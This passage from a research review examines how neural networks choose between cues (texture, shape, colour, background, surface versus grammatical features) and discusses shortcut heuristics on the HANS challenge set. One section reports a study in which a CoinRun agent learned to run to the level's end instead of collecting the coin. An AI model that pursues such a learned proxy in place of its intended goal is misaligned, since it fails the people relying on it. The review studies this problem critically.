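Accuracy may fall after an alteration because the network has lost a cue it needed, or because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 64%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not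 use it.

Retraining the network on the altered images solves this problem, but it tests how much information those images still contain, not which cues the original network used. The retrained network may use cues that the original ignored.

An alteration can also add misleading cues. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and found that ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. A vision transformer that skipped the missing patches tended to keep its original prediction or make a related one.

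Patch shuffle also creates a grid, so Burgert and colleagues drew the same grid lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling, so the lines account for about half of the loss. The ResNet-50 with modern training kept 55% and 34%, so the lines account for about two-thirds of its loss. The lines barely affected ConvNeXtV2, which kept 91% with them and 35% with full shuffling. The researchers rightly say that block edges cannot explain the whole effect, and the lines also interrupt some real contours. Still, for some networks, a large part of the apparent reliance on local shape could be a reaction to the grid.

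The training settings that Burgert and colleagues list also suggest that modern training may partly teach networks to tolerate cut-up images rather than to recognise objects in a more human way. Eight of the 12 networks were trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and so makes straight, artificial edges familiar. These eight kept 44–76% of their accuracy when local shape was removed, while the other four kept 22–42%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similar alterations in training may affect their results. But the two groups differ in many other respects, and Burgert and colleagues compiled the settings from several sources, some of them incomplete.

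The results also depend on the scoring. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the probability, so any probability on an irrelevant class such as "jigsaw puzzle" counted against it. When the researchers used the network's highest-scoring answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, about the same as people.

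Researchers also disagree about what shuffling removes. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) treats a large drop in accuracy as a sign that a network relies on global structure, whereas Burgert and colleagues take the drop on a 6 × 6 grid as a sign that it relies on local shape. If images are cut into too many pieces, the test can stop distinguishing between networks. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), all the networks performed about equally on small images cut into an 8 × 8 grid because so little useful information remained.

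A background is easier to remove cleanly than an animal's texture because the background and the animal occupy different pixels. The animal's shape and texture share the same pixels, so no edit can cut out one and leave the other untouched. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use images in which a bird appears in front of land or water. They compare each image with a matched one that has the same bird without the misleading background, and they discard pairs in which the edit fails or leaves obvious traces.

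### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that Burgert and colleagues compared alterations of unequal strength. If shuffling destroys more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a car than the bilateral filter does, a network may lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it relies more on texture. The earlier checks on shape and texture do not solve this, because an image's shape score can drop sharply while the object stays easy to recognize, as when a whole photograph of a cat is moved sideways by five pixels.

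Jiang and colleagues propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). It measures how much harder it becomes to separate the categories after an alteration. For any set of images, category separability is

J = S_B / S_W

S_B, the between-category scatter, adds up the squared distance from each image's category average to the overall average. S_W, the within-category scatter, adds up the squared distance from each image to its own category average. Categories are easy to separate when their averages lie far apart and their members lie close together. The index is

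SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as separable as before, and higher values mean more damage.

Suppose each image has a single feature value. Two cats have values of 1 and 3, and two cars have values of 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so S_B is 4 × 3², or 36. Each image lies 1 from its category average, so S_W is 4 × 1², or 4, and J is 36/4, or 9. Blurring the images moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the cars to 6 and 8. The category averages are now 3 and 7, so S_B falls to 4 × 2², or 16, while S_W stays at 4. J is now 16/4, or 4, and the SDI of the blur is 1 − 4/9, or .56. A fair test would compare this blur with a change to shape that also has an SDI of about .56.

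Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to disrupt texture. To disrupt shape, they replaced patch shuffle with grid distortion, which warps the image without creating cut edges. They varied the strength of both alterations and compared five ImageNet-trained CNNs over the range of SDI values that both covered. At similar SDI values, all five lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

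The result may have reversed more because the alterations changed than because the index matched their damage. Before matching, Jiang and colleagues tried one typical setting of each alteration, and four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, along with an alteration that rotates the squares in place, and found much the same pattern as with their main alterations. The switch from cut-up squares to smooth warping is therefore the likelier source of the disagreement.

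SDI also has limits, because it measures only the category information captured by a fixed set of handcrafted features. These describe brightness patterns at several scales in different regions of the image. If the features are more sensitive to warping than CNNs are, a blur will harm CNNs more than a warp with the same SDI, whatever cues they rely on. This greater sensitivity is plausible because the features record where each pattern lies, and warping moves the patterns.

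Overfitting may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues used 800 original images to find the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories, starting from as many as 512 dimensions, and then measured J for the originals on those same 800 images. With so many dimensions and so few images, some of the separation probably comes from accidents of particular photographs. Nearly any alteration would then raise the SDI, even one that removes nothing useful. Computing the index for the five-pixel shift would be a simple check.

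Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of the distance between categories, but these do not address the choice of features. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the alterations, networks, images and features they used. Researchers could also retrain networks on the altered images, as in the experiment by Hooker and colleagues, and use their accuracy to estimate how much usable information remains.

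### Two animals from the same pieces

A shuffled photograph no longer shows a whole object, so a network's failure on it is hard to interpret. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both images show a whole animal and have the same number of cut edges.

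They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the model estimates how to make the current image look more like a wolf and how to make a rearranged copy look more like an elephant. The program puts the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first and uses the sum to update the image. By the end, the same pieces look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

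The test has 72 pairs of images drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). A network that used only the pieces and ignored their arrangement would give the same answer to both images in a pair, so it would score zero, though it might name about half of the individual images correctly.

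Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. ResNet-50 scored 16.7% (12 of 72 pairs). The vision transformer ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs, scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same design trained on images and their captions, scored 77.8%. The two transformers are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the difference. The best networks came close to the human score.

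Part of this gap may have other causes. The anagrams look like paintings because Doshi and colleagues prompted the diffusion model to make them that way, and SigLIP was probably trained on many more paintings than a network trained mainly on ImageNet photographs. SigLIP also classified each image by matching it to written category names, while the supervised transformer used its ImageNet classes. Testing both networks on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals would show how much these differences matter.

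Across all the networks, the configural shape score correlated with shape bias at .64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on images with random painting styles and training against adversarial perturbations both raised shape bias considerably, but improved performance on the anagrams little or not at all. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without getting better at using the arrangement of an object's parts.

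A network might still solve the anagrams by using the new contours that form where two pieces meet. To test this, Doshi and colleagues used BagNets, CNNs that can only combine evidence from small patches of the image. The patches are large enough to cover a join between pieces but much too small to cover an animal. The best BagNet reached 61% on ImageNet but solved only about 4 of the 72 anagrams, so local clues at the joins do not seem to be enough.

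They then looked for the cause inside two transformers, which pass information between image patches through a mechanism called attention. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels and scored 61.1%, uses patches 14 pixels wide. The researchers changed one stage of processing at a time, letting each patch receive information only from patches up to one or two steps away, or only from patches farther away. The summary that the network uses for its final answer could still receive information from every patch.

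DINOv2's score dropped sharply when patches in the middle stages could use only their close neighbours, but barely changed when they could use only more distant patches. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had done poorly on the anagrams, depended less on distant patches. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation because they come from intervening on the network and measuring the change in its performance.

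But "distant" means only more than two patches (about 28 pixels) away, and each piece of an anagram is at least four patches wide, so some of the exchanges the researchers blocked would have been within a single piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, but not how much of the animal the network has to combine.

### Between texture and whole shape

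These results are easier to reconcile if ImageNet-trained CNNs mostly use structures a few dozen pixels across, such as the curve of an ear together with the fur around it. Many such structures fit inside the 75-pixel squares of a 3 × 3 grid, but a 6 × 6 grid cuts through them. They survive the bilateral filter, which preserves strong edges, and gentle warping damages them less than blur does. A network that relies on them would also do poorly on anagrams, which rearrange the same pieces, and ResNet-50 does. This explanation also fits the earlier finding by Baker and colleagues that altering local contours made CNNs fail even when the overall shape was intact.

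Much of the dispute, then, is about what counts as texture. Style transfer carries small pieces of contour along with the surface pattern, so the conflict test can count an answer based on those pieces as a texture answer. Burgert and colleagues count the same kind of structure as local shape. The conflict test and the suppression test may therefore be detecting the same reliance on small pieces of contour under different names. This interpretation is tentative, because block edges explain part of the damage from shuffling and nobody has matched blur and warping on a fully convincing scale.

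The standard ResNet-50 makes little use of whole shape, meaning how an object's parts fit together. Reducing a network's reliance on texture does not reliably increase its use of whole shape. SigLIP and DINOv2 do use it, so the limitation is not common to all neural networks.

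## Networks trained on cues the experimenter controls

A network trained on ImageNet may rely on texture more than shape because texture predicts the classes better in those photographs, or because texture is easier to learn. Tests on finished networks can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows how well each cue predicts the class across a million photographs. Researchers can separate them by making training data in which two or more cues predict the class equally well, training a network from scratch, and testing it on inputs where the cues indicate different classes. If the network still follows one cue, the reason can't be that this cue was more predictive in training.

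Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained networks on black-and-white images 30 pixels wide. Each image had two cues to its class, the distribution of scattered pixels and the mix of plus signs and crosses among three small symbols. A network trained on images with both cues recognised the class 96% of the time from the scatter alone, but only 33% of the time from the symbols alone, which is chance with three classes.

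A network of this kind trained on symbols alone reached 100%, so the symbols were not too difficult for it. But it needed an average of 849 passes through the training data, compared with 95 for a network trained on the scatter alone. When Wolnitza and Dellen made the scatter misleading in 23% of the training images, the network learned both cues and scored 85% on symbols and 77% on scatter.

### Colour, size, shape and orientation

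*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared more cues and more kinds of network. Its main images show a simple figure on a black background. The figure's colour, size, shape and orientation each take three values. In the training images all four change together, so any one is enough to identify the class. The test images include every combination of their values.

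For each cue, the researchers calculate how often the network gives the answer that the cue indicates. Suppose there are only two cues, colour and shape, and each can indicate any of three answers, which makes nine combinations. A network that always follows colour gives the colour answer on all nine and the shape answer on the three where the cues agree, so it scores 100% for colour and 33% for shape. A network that guesses at random scores 33% for both on average.

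Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feedforward network, a CNN and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three strongly preferred colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored about 33% for every other cue, so they seem to have used colour alone. The CNN also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When colour varied at random and so was no longer a cue, size became the preferred cue.

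Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, choosing training images in which age, gender and ethnicity predicted the class equally well. The networks generally preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these cues fully explained the networks' near-perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, and the researchers suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled. Experimenters can equalise only the cues they have labels for, so they can be much less sure that they have covered every useful cue in photographs than in drawn figures.

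### Are simpler cues more likely to win?

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order of preference to the complexity of the cues. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general method can calculate this length, so they instead counted the adjustable values in the smallest version of their CNN that could learn a cue's labels with less than 1% error on the training images.

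They also compared how easily a CNN stopped using each cue. They trained the CNN to use one cue, then shifted its parameters by random amounts and retrained it on images where all the cues agreed. The further they could shift the parameters before the retrained network stopped using the original cue, the larger that cue's "basin of attraction".

| Cue | Values needed to learn it | Order of preference in the CNN | Order by size of basin |
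|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Their theoretical argument starts from an earlier result about networks with randomly chosen internal values. The probability p(f) that such a network computes a function f has an approximate upper limit:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a were 1, adding ten bits to a function's complexity would lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000. Scimeca and colleagues reason that if solutions based on colour are far more common among all possible networks, training is more likely to find one of them.

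The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Training does not pick networks at random, and the formula gives only an upper limit on the probability. Two unrelated orders of four cues would be identical one time in 24. Size and shape also swap places when the researchers rank the cues by their basins. Comparing different cues cannot isolate the effect of complexity, since colour differs from orientation in many other ways. A stronger test would make the same cue easier or harder to use without changing its validity.

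### Availability can outweigh validity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right class) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In their experiments, predictivity is the same as cue validity because each cue points to one of the two classes on every input.

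Each training example starts as two numbers, one for each cue. A positive number points to one class and a negative number to the other. The predictivity of cue i is

ρᵢ = Pr(y = sign(zᵢ))

where y is the right class, written as +1 or −1, and zᵢ is the cue's number. The researchers multiply each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 input values in a fixed random pattern, and add the two patterns together. A larger factor makes a cue more available but leaves its predictivity the same, because multiplying a number by 64 does not change its sign.

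When both cues had a predictivity of .9, the networks preferred the more available one. They could prefer the more available cue even when it was less predictive, if its amplification was high enough. In one condition that produced a bias, the less predictive cue had a predictivity of .85, compared with .9 for the other cue, but its amplification was 64 times as high.

The .05 gap between the two cues matters because the cues are correlated, so the weaker one adds little information to the stronger one. From the settings that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues give, we can calculate that the best possible rule would give the .9 cue about two and a half times the weight of the .85 cue. They measure a network's bias as its reliance on the more available cue minus the best rule's reliance on that cue, so sensible use of a weaker cue does not count as bias.

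A linear network, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, showed relatively little of this bias. Adding one layer of nonlinear units produced a clear bias, and adding more layers increased it. A linear network is in effect a weighted-additive rule with learned weights, so in this experiment such a rule weighted the cues roughly as it should, while more flexible networks did not.

A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one nonlinear layer gives a similar result. In this analysis, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the amplification and μ grows with predictivity. A predictivity of .9 gives a μ of 1.28, and .85 gives 1.04, so the less predictive cue should have more influence once its amplification is about 24% higher than the other's. The analysis predicts which cue has more influence but not how much more. The proof relies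 on several approximations, and the two cues differ only in the ninth derivative of the analysis's measure of sensitivity, so the effect could be very small.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on images containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied on the colour of the larger object, even when that colour was somewhat less predictive. Tartaglini and colleagues found that fading the textured background in conflict images made networks answer by shape more often. The effect of size may help explain this, because fading reduced the area the texture covered as well as making the picture more natural.

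The researchers varied how well the background in photographs of birds predicted the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, so the researchers concluded that it was more available. That inference alone is circular, because the only evidence of availability is the preference it is supposed to explain. To test availability separately, they reduced the background's area or removed its colour, and both changes improved accuracy on birds against misleading backgrounds.

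### What happens to the losing cue

A network may make little use of a cue because it doesn't extract the cue, or because it extracts the cue but gives it little weight. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much information about each cue remained inside networks. They made images that varied in shape, texture and colour, with ten options for each, and trained two CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify them. They then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier to predict each property from the networks' internal activity.

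Even untrained networks carried information about colour, shape and texture. Colour was the easiest to read and texture the hardest. Training a network to classify one property made that property easier to read and the other two harder, though the classifier could still identify them more often than chance.

When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, one always ended up much easier to decode from the trained network. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, training partly suppressed the less decodable property, leaving it harder to decode than before training.

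Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy cue and a hard one. A weighted sum of the inputs could extract the easy cue, while the hard one required combining them nonlinearly. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, but in some cases the network suppressed it in favour of an easy cue that was right less often. This result resembles the later ones on availability, but it concerns the information inside the network, which need not determine its answer.

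### Surface and grammatical cues in sentences

Researchers can use language models to test whether experience can change which cue a network relies on. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict words in a large body of text. They can then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining and made the fine-tuning examples ambiguous.

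Warstadt and colleagues built 20 classification tasks by pairing four grammatical cues with five surface cues. In one task, every training sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and no training sentence in the second class has either property. A model can therefore learn a grammatical rule about the main verb or a surface rule about the word "the". The test sentences separate the two rules, for instance by having a main verb in "-ing" but no "the". They were written from different templates than the training sentences, so that a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar sentence pattern.

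They scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical rule. The score is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical cue and −1 if it always follows the surface cue. A model that puts half of the sentences in each class and follows the grammatical cue on 75% of them scores .5. They also trained each model on unambiguous versions of the tasks, and compared its preferences only if it could learn each cue on its own.

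The researchers pretrained 12 versions of the RoBERTa model on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical cues when nothing else predicted the answer, but they used the surface cue when both kinds of cue predicted it. Only the public version used the grammatical cue with some regularity in that case.

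Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammar long before they learn to prefer it over surface cues. They also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the ambiguous training sentences with ones that supported only the grammatical rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to that rule, and the public version needed few or none. So pretraining had changed the smaller models too, even where they still preferred the surface cue.

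The kind of text, as well as the amount, could explain the public version's advantage. The researchers' own models learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, while the public version had also learned from news and web pages. Pretraining the same model on 30 billion words of Wikipedia-like text would separate the two explanations, but that much may not exist.

### How long the effects of early training last

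If experience changes which cue a network prefers, developers might protect it by making a misleading cue useless early in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid artificial textures over small photographs of objects from ten classes. The object always indicated the correct class, while the texture matched it in anywhere from 10% to 100% of the early training images. With ten classes, a 10% match is chance level, so the texture carries no information.

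They then fine-tuned the networks on images where the texture was highly predictive. The table gives averages for two CNNs on images where object and texture conflict.

| Early images in which texture matched | Object answers before fine-tuning | Texture answers before fine-tuning | Object answers after one pass | Texture answers after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
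| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

One pass through the new training images removed most of the benefit. After 48 passes, every network gave the texture answer every time, whatever its early training. Park and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep the misleading cue unreliable throughout training, because the benefit of doing so only early on does not last.

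Before fine-tuning, nearly two-thirds of the answers that the networks in the first row gave on the conflict images matched neither the object nor the texture, so they had few object answers to lose. They had learned to ignore texture but not to recognise the objects well. A network that recognised the objects better might keep its preference for longer, and an easier experiment by Park and colleagues with handwritten digits suggests this. They fine-tuned a small CNN that had first been trained on images whose textures matched the digit only 25% of the time. After one pass of fine-tuning, it still gave the digit answer on 63% of conflict images.

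In the middle rows, too, the networks favored the more available cue over the more valid one. When texture matched the object in half of the early images, the networks followed texture on 56% of conflict images and the object on 15%, although the object cue was always correct.

Blurring or otherwise degrading the images did not reduce reliance on texture if the texture still predicted the class. In one comparison, Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a frozen vision transformer. One was trained on clear images whose textures matched the class 50% of the time, and the other on degraded images whose textures always matched. Both scored about 89% on ordinary test images, but on conflict images the first gave the object answer 72.5% of the time and the second only 3.7%.

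### Does convolution cause the texture preference?

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that the texture preference comes from the structure of CNNs and that no amount of data will remove it. Convolution's small filters favour local patterns, and pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, discards some information about where each part of an object lies.

In one experiment, networks were trained on images 28 pixels wide that contained either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. The objects varied in size and position, and shape and texture predicted the category equally well. The networks were nearly perfect when the cues agreed, but followed texture when the textures were swapped. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone.

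This shows a texture preference that unequal validity cannot explain, but it does not show that convolution is the cause. Kayyam ran the same tests on a vision transformer and on a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution or pooling. He reports that texture alone consistently beat shape alone, and he notes no exception for either network. He writes that texture reliance in a multilayer perceptron "must emerge from data alone". If a network without convolution relies more on texture than on shape when trained on the same images, convolution is not necessary for the effect.

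Kayyam's results are easier to explain by availability than by local bias. Stripes and dots affect pixels across the whole object, while a small square differs from a small circle mainly at the corners. Making the stripes fainter would test this explanation, because the networks should then use shape more often without any change to their structure. Kayyam could argue that vision transformers share some of the CNN's local bias because they also start from small patches, but this would not explain the perceptron's results, since it receives all the pixels at once.

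The texture-only test may also have been easier than the shape-only test. Kayyam filled the whole image with texture to remove any outline, which gave the networks more texture than they had seen in training.

Other experiments contradict the claim that CNNs must favour texture. Hermann and Lampinen found that shape was easier than texture to read from CNNs that had learned from both. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that CNNs learn shape at least as easily as texture when the labels require it. When Park and colleagues trained small networks on drawn shapes with highly predictive textures, a transformer classified 94% of conflict images by texture and a CNN classified 88% that way.

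A network's structure can still strengthen or weaken the preference for texture. On the handwritten digits, a network built on attention was much less affected by texture than the small CNN. Kayyam also found that a CNN with fewer active units made more use of shape on his squares and circles, though not on textured digits or clothing, where the change did not help. His experiment gives no reason to think that convolution creates the preference.

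### An agent that runs past the coin

The same design works for agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward.

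When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually still ran to the end of the level, often straight past the coin. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so unfamiliar levels had not simply confused it. Randomizing the coin's position in even a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it.

The result rules out that the agent was following the coin wherever it lay, but leaves several other explanations open. The agent may have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, to move right whenever the way was clear, or to approach a coin only when it lies next to the wall. These explanations predict the same behaviour as long as every level ends on the right. A level that ends on the left would separate the first two, and a level with a coin by one wall but not the other would help test the third.

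It is also unclear whether the agent had a goal in any strong sense. An agent that plans a route to the wall and one that has only learned to press "right" and jump at obstacles could make the same moves in all of these levels. A level where the only route to the end first leads left would better distinguish them. Training with the coin in varied places doesn't settle which rule the original agent followed, because it produces a new agent that may follow a different one.

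### From small tasks to large models

The order of preference among cues in these experiments does not transfer reliably even between small tasks. CNNs preferred shape to texture in Hermann and Lampinen's images, but texture to shape in Kayyam's. The order seems to depend on how large, distinct and easy to extract each cue is in the researchers' images. These experiments also do not measure reliance on texture in natural photographs, which Burgert and colleagues did measure.

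The more general finding, that networks can favour an available cue over a more valid one, has better support. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found this with abstract numbers, drawn objects and photographs. They also report that networks pretrained on ImageNet respond to changes in the availability of the background.

Pretraining can also make a difficult cue easier to use. Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of frozen image encoders, most of them pretrained, including DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. With textures that matched the object 75% of the time, these classifiers gave the object answer on 45% of conflict images and the texture answer on 29%. Networks trained from scratch had given the object answer on 9% and the texture answer on 75%. The pretrained encoders probably already made the objects easy to recognise, much as more pretraining had made RoBERTa more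 likely to use grammar.

But pretraining did not help the image classifiers much when texture matched the object in all the new training data, and they gave the texture answer on 86% of conflict images. A small synthetic task is therefore most likely to predict how a large pretrained model behaves when the new training data contain no examples that separate the cues. Where such examples exist, a large model may need far fewer of them than a small network does. Warstadt and colleagues found this for RoBERTa, which is much smaller than current language models. Repeating their ambiguous tasks on current models would show whether the trend continues.

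## Challenge sets where a heuristic gives the wrong answer

Warstadt and colleagues deliberately trained language models on sentences in which two cues always agreed. Ordinary training data can unintentionally be almost as ambiguous. Researchers use challenge sets to find out which rule a model has learned from such data. In a challenge set, a specific heuristic gives the wrong answer on known items. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a widely used challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

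In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if the premise contradicts it, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A premise that someone lives in a town is neutral towards the hypothesis that they have a house there, because they might live in a flat. Many models learn the task from MNLI, which has 392,702 labelled training pairs.

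### Three heuristics and 30,000 sentence pairs

McCoy and colleagues expected models trained on MNLI to learn three heuristics, each of which predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats the premise in a particular way. For each heuristic, the table gives a pair that it labels incorrectly and the number of MNLI training pairs that support or contradict the heuristic.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis on which it is wrong | Pairs in support | Pairs against |
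|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up entirely of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

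Full lexical overlap has a cue validity of 89% in MNLI (2,158 of 2,419 pairs). It occurs in only 0.6% of the training pairs, and a model that always followed it would get 261 pairs wrong, or about one in 1,500 of all training pairs, so training on MNLI does little to correct this heuristic. About half of the 261 pairs also have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by adding a second heuristic about negation and keeping the first.

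The three heuristics are nested. Every constituent of the premise is also a subsequence of it, and every subsequence contains only words from the premise, so the overlap heuristic predicts "entailment" for every item in HANS. To distinguish the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues chose items for each one that no narrower heuristic also covers.

Each of the three heuristics has five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The nouns and verbs were chosen to combine plausibly in either direction, since doctors can pay actors and actors can pay doctors. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without comparing it with the premise.

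McCoy and colleagues also controlled for the grammatical patterns in which verbs appear. In "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", the doctor believes a claim, not necessarily the lawyer. A model trained only on examples of "believe" with a person as its object could hardly be expected to interpret this sentence correctly. They therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each pattern the templates need.

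### Scores far below chance

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. One ignored word order, one read words in sequence and one used a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The fourth was BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, which scored 84% on the MNLI test set. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so the researchers counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment.

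All four models were almost always right on items where the heuristics give the right answer. On items where the heuristics give the wrong answer, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two labels.

Such a low score is better evidence of a specific rule than a score of 50%. A model might score 50% because it finds the sentences confusing, guesses, or applies several rules that partly cancel out. A model that guessed on 1,000 items would practically never score below 10%, so one that gets nearly every item wrong must be responding consistently to something. The heuristics also predicted in advance which items the model would get wrong.

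Averaging the scores on the two halves of the test hides this evidence. A model that always follows the overlap heuristic scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives an overall HANS accuracy of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B IT, a small language model from Google. Without separate scores for the two halves, this figure could come from either the heuristic or guessing.

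A very low score can also come from a model that gives one answer to everything. In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026), a DeBERTa model got 0 of 188 inferences right because it answered "neutral" every time and "neutral" was never the right label. The four models' accuracy on MNLI shows that they don't give the same answer to every input. But every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any pair of short, simple sentences would get the same scores as one that used overlap. Adding pairs such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "The doctor paid the lawyer" would separate the two explanations, because the overlap heuristic does not predict "entailment" for them.

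People also make mistakes on HANS. Three linguists averaged 97%, while 95 online workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded everyone who failed simple control questions. The workers were about equally accurate when the right answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%), so the heuristics probably don't explain their errors. Some of the sentences are hard to read. In earlier psychological research, people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" sometimes answered that Jerry had played the violin.

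### One heuristic, applied unevenly

BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 39% on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor". If BERT had always followed the overlap heuristic, it would have scored 0% on every template that contradicts the heuristic. Random departures from the heuristic would not explain the difference, because they should affect both templates about equally.

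The 39% also overstates how well BERT understood conjunctions. The next table shows how often BERT answered "entailment" for similar templates with opposite labels.

| Construction in the premise | "Entailment" answers when correct | "Entailment" answers when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passive ("were helped by") | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase ("behind the manager") | 100% | 75% |
| Relative clause ("who the tourists saw") | 99% | 82% |
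| Conjunction ("and") | 77% | 61% |
| Clause after a word such as "because" or "unless" | 100% | 50% |

BERT answered "entailment" less often for conjunctions in general, including when that was the right answer. The difference between the two columns is 16 percentage points for conjunctions, compared with 25 for prepositional phrases. BERT distinguished best between words like "because", which imply that the clause after them is true, and words like "unless", which do not, and it made no distinction with passives.

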